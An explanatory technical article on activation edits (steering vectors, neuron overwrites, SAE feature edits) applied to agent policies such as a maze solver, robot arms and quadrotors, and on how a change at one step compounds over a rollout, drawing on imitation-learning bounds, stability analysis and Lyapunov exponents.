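# Activation edits in agents that act: how a change to one action spreads through a whole trajectory

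## What is an activation edit, and what changes when the edited network is an agent?

An activation edit changes some of a neural network's activations, the numbers each layer computes and passes on, while the network runs. It leaves the trained weights as they are. Researchers developed the technique largely on language models, where it can push the text towards a topic or a tone. They have since applied it to networks that choose actions, including one that solves mazes and others that control robot arms and small flying robots.

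When a network controls an agent, its output is an action, and that action changes the network's next input. If an edit changes one motor command so that a robot turns slightly to the left, the camera image changes too, and the next command depends on that image. An edit can therefore have a large effect on one decision and a small effect on the whole run, or the reverse.

### Agents, policies and rollouts

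The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that interacts with an environment step by step. At step t the agent is in a state s, its policy π picks an action a, and the environment returns a new observation. The state is the situation itself, and the observation is the part of it that the agent receives. An agent that sees a maze from above observes the whole state, but a robot with a camera observes only part of it. In Murphy's example, the robot sees an image of a door that could be in many places, each calling for a different action. Where the difference doesn't matter, "state" covers both.

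A policy, written π(a | s), is a function from what the agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Here the function is a neural network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a maze agent that takes in a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and outputs probabilities for five actions: up, down, left, right and nothing. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a much larger policy, built on a vision-language model, that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands.

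One run from a start state to the end of the episode is a rollout. It lasts T steps, and the sequence of states and actions along the way is its trajectory. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, often with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. Leaving the rewards out, Murphy's formula for the probability of a trajectory τ is

p(τ) = p₀(s₀) × the product, over t = 0, …, T − 1, of π(aₜ | sₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

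An edit changes only the π factors, but there are T of them, and the environment's factors determine the states in which the policy acts next.

### How an edit is made

Write h for the activations of one layer, a list of numbers. The commonest edit adds a fixed list v of the same length, the steering vector, multiplied by a number α, the steering strength:

h′ = h + αv.

The later layers then compute with h′ instead of h. Setting α = 0 leaves the network unchanged. A negative α reverses the direction of the edit but doesn't always reverse the behaviour. Researchers also call α the coefficient or the steering factor.

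The vector is usually a difference between activations. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) describes *difference-in-means* as the most widely used method. It averages the network's activations over each of two sets of inputs that differ in one respect, then subtracts one average from the other. Mini and colleagues used a single pair of inputs. Their maze agent had learned to look for cheese, so they took its activations for a maze with the cheese and subtracted those for the same maze without it. The result is a "cheese vector" of 32,768 numbers.

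An edit can also overwrite activations instead of adding to them. In another experiment, Mini and colleagues set just one of those 32,768 activations to +5.5, at a position in the layer's grid that corresponds to a place in the maze. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) applies the same idea to robots by finding clusters of neurons associated with a concept such as "fast", "up" or "careful" and setting their values to a constant.

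Single neurons often mix several meanings, so some researchers edit activations through a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network that converts activations into a few active features from a large set and can convert those features back into activations. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) use one to steer a team of quadrotors in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*. They change a chosen feature f to m·f + c, leave the others alone, and feed the decoded activations back into the policy. Because decoding is only approximate, passing activations through the SAE could worsen the policy's performance even without an edit. To test this, they set m = 1 and c = 0, which leaves the feature unchanged, and measured a formation error of 0.284, compared with 0.280 for the untouched policy.

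### From one changed number to a changed trajectory

An activation edit changes the activations of one layer. The later layers then produce different action probabilities, and at some steps the agent picks a different action as a result. That action leads to a different next state and a different observation, so the activations at the edited layer already differ from those in an unedited run before the edit is applied again. From then on, both the edit and the changed situation affect what the agent does. Das and colleagues say this distinguishes robots from earlier work on steering, because the edit affects future observations as well as the current action.

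The *single-step effect* of an edit is the change it makes to the action probabilities at a fixed state. It can be measured from recorded states by running the network on each one with and without the edit. The *trajectory effect* is the change the edit makes to the outcome or path of whole rollouts, so measuring it requires letting the agent act. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, make a similar distinction between features of one point in a trajectory and features of the whole trajectory. They add that later interventions cannot undo a choice the robot has already carried out.

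A toy example shows how much the two can differ. An agent starts on square 1 of a five-square corridor, and the episode ends with a reward of 1 when it reaches square 5. Square 3 has a side door into a room with no way back and no reward. At each step the agent goes either forward or sideways. If it goes sideways on square 3, it passes through the door; on squares 1, 2 and 4, it bumps into the wall and loses a step. The unedited policy π goes sideways 1% of the time on every square, so its rollouts supply recorded states from squares 1 to 4 in nearly equal numbers. A test on these states gives the average single-step effect below.

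| Edit | Average change in the probability of "sideways" | Rollouts that end in the side room |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% |
| +20 points on every square | +20 points | 21% |
| +40 points on squares 1 and 2 only | +20 points | 1% |
| +80 points on square 3 only | +20 points | 81% |
| −1 point on squares 1, 2 and 4, +2 on square 3 | −0.25 points | 3% |

Three of these edits score the same on recorded states, but their effects range from a delay of about 1.4 steps, with the outcome unchanged, to almost total failure. The last edit makes the agent go sideways less often on average and triples the number of rollouts that end in the room.

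Square 3 is a *branch point*, a state where different actions lead to lastingly different futures. A bump into the wall is *recoverable*, since the agent can easily undo it. The room is *absorbing*, which means the agent can't leave once it enters. Some environments are *chaotic*, so even a tiny deviation grows exponentially. The action probabilities don't show which of these properties a state or environment has.

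Researchers working on self-driving cars call this problem the gap between open-loop and closed-loop evaluation. An open-loop test scores a driving policy on recordings of human driving, while a closed-loop test lets the policy drive, usually in a simulator. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, attributes the disagreement between the two tests partly to their different *state distributions*, or how often each state occurs. The open-loop test uses the expert's distribution, and the closed-loop test uses the policy's own. In *VISTA 2.0* (2021), a policy trained to imitate human drivers had a lower error on recorded states than another policy, but the other policy kept closer to the middle of the road when both were driving.

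Tests on recorded states can still be informative. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving methods and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between a modern open-loop score and the closed-loop score. The rankings still clearly disagreed in places, because methods that drove slowly to stay safe ranked high on recordings but lost points in closed loop for timing out. The sample is small, and the methods were separately trained planners rather than edited copies of one planner, so we can't assume the same correlation holds for steering.

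### An edited policy is another policy

Why should findings about trained planners bear on edited networks at all? The answer is a line of algebra. A typical layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W and adds a constant list b, the bias. Add a steering vector to the result and

Wx + b + αv = Wx + (b + αv).

The edit is equivalent to changing the bias from b to b + αv. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this equivalence to group steering with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning that changes W shifts the activations by an amount that depends on the input, whereas a steering vector always shifts them by the same amount. The resulting shift in the *action* still varies from state to state, because the later layers are not linear. Mini and colleagues likewise describe their cheese vector as a custom bias term. Unlike the bias of an ordinary convolutional layer, their vector varies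 from place to place across the layer's grid.

Overwriting a neuron with a constant is equivalent to deleting the neuron and adding its fixed contribution to the next layer's bias. Multiplying an SAE feature produces a shift whose size depends on the current activation, so it is not a bias change. The edited network is still a policy, because it still maps observations to action probabilities. Whatever is known about comparing two policies therefore applies to the original policy π and to π_α, the policy with an edit of strength α.

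Quite a lot is known. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, start from an exact identity for the difference in expected return J between any two policies. For an edited and an unedited one it reads

J(π_α) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average of A(s, a), with s drawn from the states π_α visits and a from the actions π_α takes there.

The advantage A(s, a) is how much better or worse it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. The average over states gives earlier visits more weight, according to γ. In the corridor, with γ so close to 1 that delay doesn't reduce the return, bumping into a wall has advantage zero. On square 3, the door has advantage −0.99 and going forward has +0.01. The edit that adds 20 points everywhere gives these advantages weights of 0.21 and 0.79. Their weighted average is −0.20, which is exactly the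 fall in return from 0.99 to 0.79.

The identity averages over the states π_α visits, while a test on recorded states averages over the states π visits. For small changes to the parameters, substituting the second average for the first is accurate to first order, and Achiam and colleagues bound the remaining error. Imitation-learning theory also bounds how such errors grow with T. The identity also requires advantages at states that π may never have reached, where there are no recordings to estimate them from.

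### Unfamiliar activations and unfamiliar states

An edit can take a network outside its training in two ways. Both may make a robot act oddly, but they have different causes and timing.

*Unfamiliar activations* are values that the later layers never received in training. They arise in the same forward pass as the edit and need no environment, so they can also occur when a language model answers a single question. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found such shifts with three common kinds of intervention, including mean-difference vectors and SAEs. Their simplest proof concerns edits that transplant part of one activation into another. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the top point gives a point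 r√2 from the centre, which is outside the disc even though both coordinates came from natural activations. The later layers may ignore the difference, or it may trigger pathways that natural activations never use. In the second case, the edit can produce behaviour that tells us little about the unedited network.

How unfamiliar the activations become depends a good deal on α. Xu and colleagues assume that the later layers decode an activation less reliably the further an edit pushes it from the region learned in training, and curves built on this assumption fit their language-model data well. A small edit may stay within that region. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the edited activations pointed in almost the same direction as the originals (cosine similarity above 0.99), and their lengths stayed within about 10% of the originals, which is no more than lengths naturally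 vary between inputs. Mini and colleagues were surprised that their maze agent still functioned with the added vectors, since nothing in its training had prepared it for them.

*Unfamiliar states*, or off-distribution states, are situations that the policy rarely or never met in training. An edit can cause them only through the agent's actions, so they take at least one step to appear and cannot appear in a test on fixed recordings. The side room in the corridor is unfamiliar to an agent that has always walked straight on, and the agent would be just as lost there with the edit switched off.

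Unfamiliar states can harm an agent's performance even without an activation edit. For one comparison, Das and colleagues trained a new network to copy their quadrotor policy from its recorded flights. The unedited copy avoided collisions in 48.0% of episodes, against 99.0% for the original on the same task, and they attributed the drop mainly to the copy flying into states unlike those it had learned from. *LaWanle* (2026) describes the same weakness in driving policies cloned from human drivers, where the policy's errors compound once the car leaves the states the drivers kept to.

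An experiment can separate the edit's direct effect on activations from its effect on which states the agent reaches. Switching the edit off halfway through a rollout removes the unfamiliar activations at the next forward pass but leaves the agent where its earlier actions put it. This is harder if the policy has a memory, because it may carry edited activations forward. Running the edit on recorded states isolates the effect on activations, because the agent's actions can't change which states come next.

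### Two meanings of "closed loop"

In a *closed loop*, the agent's actions determine its later inputs. Buurmeijer and colleagues use the term "closed-loop trajectory" in this sense, when each action is sent to the environment and produces the next input. Any agent that acts for itself is in a closed loop, no matter how crude the edit is.

Other authors use "closed-loop" to mean that the edit itself responds to measurements, an idea that *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) applies to language models. Das and colleagues use the term in both senses. In their title, it refers to an edit that a small second network recomputes at every step from the robot's situation, but they also write of small edits accumulating through the "closed-loop dynamics", which would happen with a constant edit too. *Feedback-controlled steering* is the better name for an edit whose strength or direction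 changes at each step with the current state or activations. Such an edit may keep an agent on course where a constant one lets it drift. The maze agent with its cheese vector has a closed loop but no feedback control, because the edit applies the same vector at every step, wherever the agent is.

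## How fast can small changes at each step add up?

A test on recorded states averages an edit's effect over the states the original policy visits, but the edited agent may visit different ones. Researchers have long studied the same mismatch in imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying an expert (a person or another program). The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action from the state. The copy is never perfect, and its mistakes take it to states that the expert's recordings don't contain.

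*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a learner that steers a car in a video game by imitating a human driver. When it occasionally steers differently from the human, the car leaves the middle of the road, the screen looks unlike most of the training images, and another mistake becomes more likely. The learner failed three or four times per lap, although it predicted the human's steering almost as well on new recordings as on its training data. More training data didn't fix this. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*, meaning that the inputs a model receives in use follow a different distribution from its training inputs.

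To apply the theory to edits, we treat the original policy π as the expert and the edited policy π_α as the imperfect copy. The first two bounds below hold for any pair of policies, so they apply even though π_α wasn't trained to resemble π.

### From a chance at each step to a gap over the whole rollout

We measure how much two policies differ at a state as half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. If π goes up with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and π_α takes the same actions with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the difference is 0.2. When both policies use the same random draw, the draw can be mapped to actions so that they choose differently 20% of the time, and no mapping gives less. We write ε for the average difference over the states the original policy visits.

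Changes in opposite directions don't cancel in ε. The last edit in the corridor example lowered the probability of "sideways" by 0.25 percentage points on average, but its ε is 1.25%.

We can compare the two policies by running both from the same start state, with the same random draws for the environment. For simplicity, we assume that ε is the same at every step and that the loss at each step is between 0 and 1.

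1. Until the policies first act differently, both agents are in the same state, which π would have reached anyway. The chance that they part at any particular step is therefore at most ε.
2. Before step t, each agent has taken t − 1 actions. The chance that they have already parted is at most (t − 1)ε, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances.
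3. For any set of states, the probability of being there at step t therefore differs between the two policies by less than tε.
4. The expected costs at step t can differ only if the agents have parted by the end of that step, so they differ by at most tε.
5. Adding up all the steps gives ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2, which is at most T²ε.

If ε varies between steps, the gap at each step is at most the sum of the ε values up to that step, and the total still can't exceed T²ε. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) established this quadratic bound for policies that imitate an expert.

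The "cost" can be any quantity between 0 and 1 at each step. For example, it could be 1 whenever a maze agent is in the left half of the maze and 0 otherwise. The bound then limits how much the edit can change the number of steps the agent spends there. A simpler bound applies to final outcomes. An edit can change the share of rollouts with a given ending by at most Tε, because a rollout can end differently only if the edited and unedited agents choose different actions at some step.

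In the corridor, an unedited rollout takes about four steps, and three of the edits have an ε of 0.2, so each can change the outcome of at most 80% of rollouts. The edit on square 3 reaches this limit exactly, raising the share that end in the side room from 1% to 81%. The edit on squares 1 and 2 has the same limit but leaves the outcome unchanged.

### When no deviation is ever repaired

The bound is quadratic because an early deviation can spoil every later step. Suppose an edited agent has a 0.001 chance of leaving the original path at each step and never returns. Over 100 steps, the expected number of deviations, counted on the original policy's states, is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The probability of having left by step t is 1 − 0.999ᵗ, which sums to about 4.9 expected steps off the path over the 100 steps.

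That average combines the about 90.5% of rollouts that are identical to unedited ones with the rest, which spend an average of 51 of their 100 steps off the path. Someone who ran ten rollouts would have a 37% chance of seeing no deviation.

The table compares this agent with one that has a 20% chance of getting back at each step after a deviation.

| Steps in the rollout (T) | Rollouts that leave the path at least once | Average steps off the path, no return | Average steps off the path, 20% chance of return per step |
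|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.055 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 368 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9,001 | 50 |

If agents can't return to the path, going from 10 to 100 steps multiplies the time spent off it by 89, close to the factor of 100 that quadratic growth would give. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 steps multiplies it by only 24, because most agents have already left the path. Once T is greater than 1/ε, the bound T²ε exceeds T, the largest possible number of steps off the path, so for this agent it gives no information beyond 1,000 steps.

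No proof can give slower growth for every problem. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains this with an example that Kääriäinen published in 2006. In the example, a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. During training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction, so one mistake can lead to the next. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the formula for this example gives 4.7 expected mistakes, almost the same as the 4.9 steps above.

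### What one wrong action can cost

Many deviations are easy to undo. A driver who drifts a little towards the edge of the road can usually steer back. To account for this, Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. They prove that the copy's extra cost is at most uTε.

The proof uses a series of mixed policies. Each follows π_α for the first k steps and π for the rest, so k = 0 gives the original policy and k = T gives the edited one. Two consecutive policies in the series differ only in how they choose the action at one step, and both follow π afterwards. If that action differs with probability ε, their expected costs differ by at most uε. There are T such pairs, so the expected costs of the original and edited policies differ by at most uTε.

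In the table's last column, one deviation lasts five steps on average. Taking u = 5 gives a bound of 5 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.5 steps, and the exact answer is 0.48.

A deviation is repairable if the original policy can get back within a few steps to the kind of state it would have been in anyway. In that case, u stays about the same however long the rollout is. Otherwise, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again. Bagnell prefers to read T as the time over which one mistake can spread rather than the number of decisions in the task.

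Because u is a maximum, one dangerous state can make it large for the whole environment. In the corridor, bumping into the wall loses one step, while going through the door loses the entire reward. The door therefore determines u even for an edit that acts only on squares 1 and 2. Weighting each difference in behaviour by the loss it causes avoids this problem and gives the exact identity that Achiam and colleagues start from.

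The ε in uTε also differs from the ε in T²ε because it is an average over the states that the *edited* policy visits, so recordings of the original policy aren't enough to measure it. This matters when an edit interferes with recovery. Suppose the agent in the table leaves the path just as rarely as before, but the edit cuts its chance of return from 20% to 2% per step. Over 100 steps, its average time off the path rises from 0.48 to 2.8 steps, but a test on the original path gives the same ε as before.

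In imitation learning, measuring this second ε is laborious because an expert has to judge the states the learner reaches. Ross and colleagues built an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) around these expert judgments. It runs the current learner, asks the expert what to do in each state the learner reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. Bagnell reports that in the racing game this brought falls per lap close to zero with the same number of expert examples.

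With an activation edit, the "expert" is the same network with the edit switched off. A researcher can run both versions at every state of an edited rollout with one extra forward pass per state. Switching the edit off after k steps produces exactly the mixed policies used in the proof, so experiments could also estimate how much a single action worsens the outcome. Memory in the policy complicates this test too.

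### When the length of the rollout stops mattering

Both bounds grow with T, but Foster and colleagues (2024) removed this growth in some cases. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) explain in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that Foster's group compares the probabilities of whole trajectories instead of single actions. The group trains the copy with the log-loss, which penalises the copy for giving the expert's recorded actions a low probability.

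The bound on an edit's effect need not depend on the number of steps, T. Let δ be the probability that an edited rollout ever departs from the original one, and suppose that a rollout's total reward always lies between 0 and R. The expected total rewards of the original and edited policies then differ by at most Rδ. If the agent gets a single reward of 1 at the end, R is 1 whatever the task's length. A training method that keeps δ below a fixed value therefore gives the same guarantee at any length.

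No such training makes δ small for an edit. If the edit has a 0.001 chance of changing the action at each step, δ rises from 1% over 10 steps to 63% over 1,000, so the length of the rollout matters. Length doesn't matter if the edit acts in only one place. In a 500-square corridor with a single side door, an edit that adds 80 points to the probability of "sideways" only at that door still has a δ near 0.8, the same as in the short corridor. ε falls to about 0.0016 because the average now includes hundreds of squares where nothing changes.

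### Robots that choose numbers instead of moves

All these results count how often two policies choose different actions. That works for a maze agent with five moves, but a robot's motor command is usually a real number, so an edited command will almost never equal the original exactly. Then ε is close to 1 even if the commands differ by only a thousandth of a millimetre, and the bounds give no information. Simchowitz and colleagues similarly prove that a learner given n exact examples can get within about 1/n of a simple curve on average and still miss its exact value almost everywhere.

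They therefore measure the distance between commands. The state x changes according to xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, aₜ), where a is the command. Small errors in a should be harmless if the system shrinks them, and Simchowitz and colleagues require it to shrink them exponentially. If two runs start a distance d apart, the effect of that difference after t steps must be at most Cρᵗd, with ρ below 1. The effect of any difference between two commands must shrink in the same way.

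With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a single push of 1 cm leaves a displacement of at most 0.35 cm ten steps later. Even if the same push comes at every step, the displacement never exceeds 10 cm.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that copying an expert can still fail badly. They assume that the expert and the dynamics are smooth and deterministic, and that the system is stable in the sense above, both when left alone and when the expert controls it. The learner sees only demonstrations, doesn't know the dynamics and can't try out actions. It must produce a smooth policy that reacts only to the current state, and any random noise in its commands must have the same distribution in every state.

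For every learning method of this kind, there is a problem in the family where the execution error over T steps is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ times the error achievable on expert data. Over 100 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 131. The growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the learner's policy is. If the system is stable only under the expert's control, the factor becomes 2ᵀ and the result holds for any learner policy, although the number of dimensions must grow slowly with T.

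The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the state is a single number. Let xₜ₊₁ = ±ρxₜ + aₜ, where ρ is now greater than 1 and the learner doesn't know the sign. Near zero, a smooth policy that keeps the state at zero once it is there acts like a = kx. Each step then multiplies x by k + ρ or k − ρ, depending on the sign. No k makes both factors smaller than 1 in absolute value, so a small error grows for at least one sign.

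This small example is unstable without control, but Simchowitz and colleagues get the same effect from two stable systems whose state has two coordinates. Their main demonstrations near the rest point vary only along the second axis, where both systems and both experts behave identically, so these demonstrations can't show which system the learner is in. Along the first axis, the two experts respond with opposite signs, and each expert's response would destabilise the other's system.

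The learner could keep both systems stable by doing nothing, but then it would copy the expert poorly. If it copies the expert along the second axis, it cancels the coupling between the axes that kept one of the systems stable. In one version of the construction, each step then multiplies an error along the first axis by k + 1.5 in one system and by k − 0.875 in the other, where k is the learner's response along that axis. The best compromise is k = −0.3125, but errors still grow by 19% per step in both systems. The first small error comes from a separate region of start states, where the learner has to estimate a curve from a limited number of examples.

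Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on this system. As training went on, the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in rollouts rose. Random commands did better than every learned policy over long rollouts. The researchers designed the system to be difficult, so we can't infer from this experiment how common such cases are among real robots.

The theorem concerns learners that have to cope with an unknown system, whereas someone who edits a policy has one network and one environment, so it doesn't prove that any particular edit will cause exponential growth. The mechanism can still occur, because an edit can change how strongly a policy reacts to its own displacement.

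Suppose a policy shrinks a displacement x by 10% at each step, so xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ, starting from x = 0.01. We can compare two edits to this policy, where the first adds 0.01 to every command and the second adds 0.15x. On states recorded from the original policy, the second edit changes each command by at most 0.0015, less than a sixth of the first edit's effect. In closed loop, the displacement under the first edit levels off at 0.1. The second edit raises the factor from 0.9 to 1.05, so the displacement reaches 1.3 after 100 steps and keeps growing. A steering vector can act like either edit, because its effect on the command can vary with the state.

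Simchowitz and colleagues also give a condition that rules out this growth. If the system is still stable under the *new* policy, the extra cost in execution is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the total command error on the expert's states. L limits how sharply the new policy's command can change with the state. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, the factor is 30 for a rollout of any length. For an edited robot, knowing whether the edited loop is stable is therefore more informative than knowing the average change in its commands.

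### Acting in chunks and learning from noisy demonstrations

Engineers who train robots by imitation already use two methods that can prevent errors from growing exponentially. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when they help. In *action chunking*, the policy observes the state once and outputs several commands, which the robot carries out before the policy observes again. Within a chunk, the commands don't react to new observations, so the policy can't amplify an error at every step by reacting badly to it. If the system is stable by itself, the error shrinks before the next observation.

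Zhang and colleagues prove that, with long enough chunks, the squared error over a whole trajectory is at most a constant times the squared error on expert data, and that this constant doesn't grow with T. The necessary chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system's stability and the policy's sensitivity. The robot must carry out the whole chunk, because predicting eight commands, using only the first and then predicting again doesn't give the same protection. In a simulated tool-hanging task, slightly longer chunks greatly improved the success rate.

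The guarantee depends on the system being stable without feedback from the policy. Many robot arms meet this condition because a fast low-level controller moves the arm to each position the policy outputs. If the system isn't stable, a chunk of wrong commands can do damage before the policy receives its next observation.

For such systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the expert's commands as the robot carries them out, while recording the commands the expert intended. The demonstrations then include small departures from the path and the expert's corrections. Some demonstrations should stay free of noise, because noise can shift the average path and the learner would copy the shift. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, behaviour cloning with enough noise performed about as well as more complicated methods that repeatedly consult the expert.

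Either method might also limit the effect of an edit, but neither theorem guarantees it. With chunks of eight commands, a 100-step rollout gives the edited network only 12 chances to react to the consequences of its own actions. But the proof for chunking assumes that the chunks are what a stabilising policy would produce in some stable model of the world, and an edited network's chunks may not be. Noisy demonstrations train the original policy to return from nearby states, but an edit could move the agent further than the noise did.

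### A push that always goes the same way

The errors of an imperfect copy may go left at one step and right at the next, so they partly cancel. A steering vector acts at every step and is usually meant to push in one direction. Suppose each step moves a car sideways by 1 cm and nothing corrects it. After 100 steps, a constant push has moved the car 100 cm, while pushes to the left or right at random have typically moved it about 10 cm. If the driver removes 10% of the displacement at each step, the displacement levels off at 10 cm with the constant push and typically about 2.3 cm with the random ones. Training a driving policy with random pushes of this size would therefore rarely put it 10 cm off course.

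The T²ε limit holds for persistent errors as well as random ones, because its derivation adds up the chances of diverging whether or not the errors are independent. A persistent edit may come closer to the limit, especially if it pushes the agent away again each time the agent recovers. Copies can also have persistent errors if they misread the same kind of state in the same way every time.

The bounds also don't depend on the direction of the change. An edit that attracts a maze agent to a corner and one that repels it can have the same ε, and an edited agent may collect more reward than the original. In imitation learning, a departure from the expert usually counts as a mistake, but someone steering an agent often wants one, so a low bound may mean that the edit is too weak to work. With an ε of 0.0001 and a rollout of 50 steps, at most 0.5% of rollouts can end differently. With an ε of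 0.05, the same calculation gives 250%, which sets no limit. Edits strong enough to change behaviour visibly may often have an ε this large.

The ε computed from recorded states also gives no information about how the edited agent acts in states the original never reaches. The derivation of T²ε therefore assumes the worst possible outcome at every step after the two agents diverge. Two edits can give identical action probabilities on every recorded state, yet a metre off the path one may turn the robot back while the other drives it into a wall. Only rollouts with the edit switched on would reveal this difference, and their results will also depend on whether deviations in that environment fade, grow or trap the agent.

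## Which environments make an edit's effect fade, and which make it grow?

Once an edited agent has left the original path, its environment and its own reactions determine how far it goes. The simplest model describes the deviation with a single number x, such as a car's distance from its usual line or a pole's tilt. At each step,

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + b,

where b is the push from the edit and a is the factor by which an existing deviation grows or shrinks. The factor a combines the environment with the policy's own reaction. If a tilt grows by 10% per step by itself and the policy removes 20% of it, then a = 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9.

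An agent that starts on the original path has a deviation of b(1 − aᵗ)/(1 − a) after t steps, or tb if a is 1. The table uses b = 0.01.

| a | Deviation after 10 steps | Deviation after 100 steps | Deviation at step 100 if the edit stops after step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.1 | 0.000005 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 1,378 | 847 |

If a is below 1, the deviation levels off at b/(1 − a), and most of it comes from recent pushes. If a is above 1, the early pushes contribute most. With a = 1.1, the first ten pushes account for 847 of the final 1,378, so switching the edit off after ten steps would still leave most of the deviation.

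Doubling b doubles every number in the table. Changing a has a larger effect when a is already close to 1. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the final level from 0.02 to 0.025, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 moves it from 0.1 to 1. The deviation also takes 69 steps to get halfway to its final level when a is 0.99, compared with 7 when a is 0.9, so a short test would miss most of the effect.

A robot's state has many coordinates, so *a* becomes a matrix. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) applies this to a four-legged robot by comparing its state once per stride, for example whenever a particular foot lands. Each eigenvalue of the stride-to-stride matrix is the factor by which the matrix scales deviations in one particular direction. The robot returns to its regular gait after a small disturbance only if every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1.

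Even in a stable system, a deviation can grow before it fades. Suppose two coordinates each keep 90% of their value at every step, and the second also adds its whole value to the first. Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so the system is stable, but pushing the second coordinate by 1 moves the first by about 3.9 after ten steps. If there is a wall 3 units away along the first coordinate, the agent hits it before the deviation fades. The constant C in the stability condition of Simchowitz and colleagues allows for this temporary growth.

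The linear model holds only near the original path. A car whose deviation grows by 10% per step leaves the road long before it reaches the 1,378 metres given by the model, and different physics applies from then on. The policy's corrections are also limited. Suppose the motor in the tilt example can remove at most 0.1 per step. With b = 0.04, the tilt levels off at 0.4, where the correction is 0.08. With b = 0.06, the linear model gives a final tilt of 0.6, but holding the pole there would require a correction of 0.12. The motor reaches its limit at a tilt of 0.5, and the tilt keeps growing after that.

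### When nothing can undo the change

Some events are absorbing, meaning the agent can't undo them. A robot can drop a glass, a walking robot can fall, or an agent that can push boxes but not pull them can push one into a corner. For these events, the probability that the event ever happens matters more than the size of the first deviation.

If an edit adds a 1% chance of such an event at every step, the share of rollouts it leaves intact after T steps is 0.99ᵀ, which is 37% after 100 steps and 5% after 300. For 95% of 300-step rollouts to stay intact, the added chance must be below about 0.017% per step, or one event in 5,800 steps. At that rate, a 1,000-step test would probably contain no such events.

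This calculation assumes that every step of every rollout carries the same risk. Suppose that one start position in ten carries a 10% risk per step and the others carry none. The average risk at the first step is still 1%, but about 90% of rollouts survive both 100 and 300 steps. The risk may also exist for only part of the task. If a robot holds a glass for 20 of its 300 steps and has a 1% chance of dropping it at each of those 20 steps, it drops the glass in 18% of rollouts.

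Whether an event is absorbing can also depend on what the agent has learned. A fall ends the task for a robot that never learned to stand up, but a robot that can stand up loses only a few seconds. By contrast, the box in the corner is stuck for every player because the puzzle's rules don't allow pulling.

Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, looked for states where trained agents get stuck. They simulated many runs from random starts, then started new runs from the places outside the goal where many of the first runs had ended. In a grid world with a U-shaped obstacle, these places together had 1.2 times the density of runs at the goal. The ratio fell to 0.07 after a correction for runs that went on to the goal, which shows that most of these places were only stops on the way.

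The result was much worse for a trained policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. The figure was 3.9 both before and after the correction, so none of the new runs reached the landing pad. Nasir and Zenati started the craft upright and motionless at different positions, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary landings fail. But a brief edit that steers the craft into one of these loops could have a lasting effect, because the original policy doesn't leave them.

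### When tiny differences keep growing

To test for chaos, we can start two copies of a deterministic system a very small distance d₀ apart and measure their distance dₜ after t steps. The *maximal Lyapunov exponent* λ is the average rate of exponential growth,

λ = (1/t) · ln(dₜ/d₀),

in the limit of an infinitely small d₀ and then an infinitely long t. In the scalar model, λ is simply ln a, which is −0.105 for a = 0.9 and +0.095 for a = 1.1. The push b has no influence, because both copies receive it and it cancels out of their difference.

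Like a runaway tilt, a chaotic system has a positive exponent, but its trajectories also stay within a limited region. Two copies separate exponentially until they are about as far apart as the region allows, and then their positions look unrelated.

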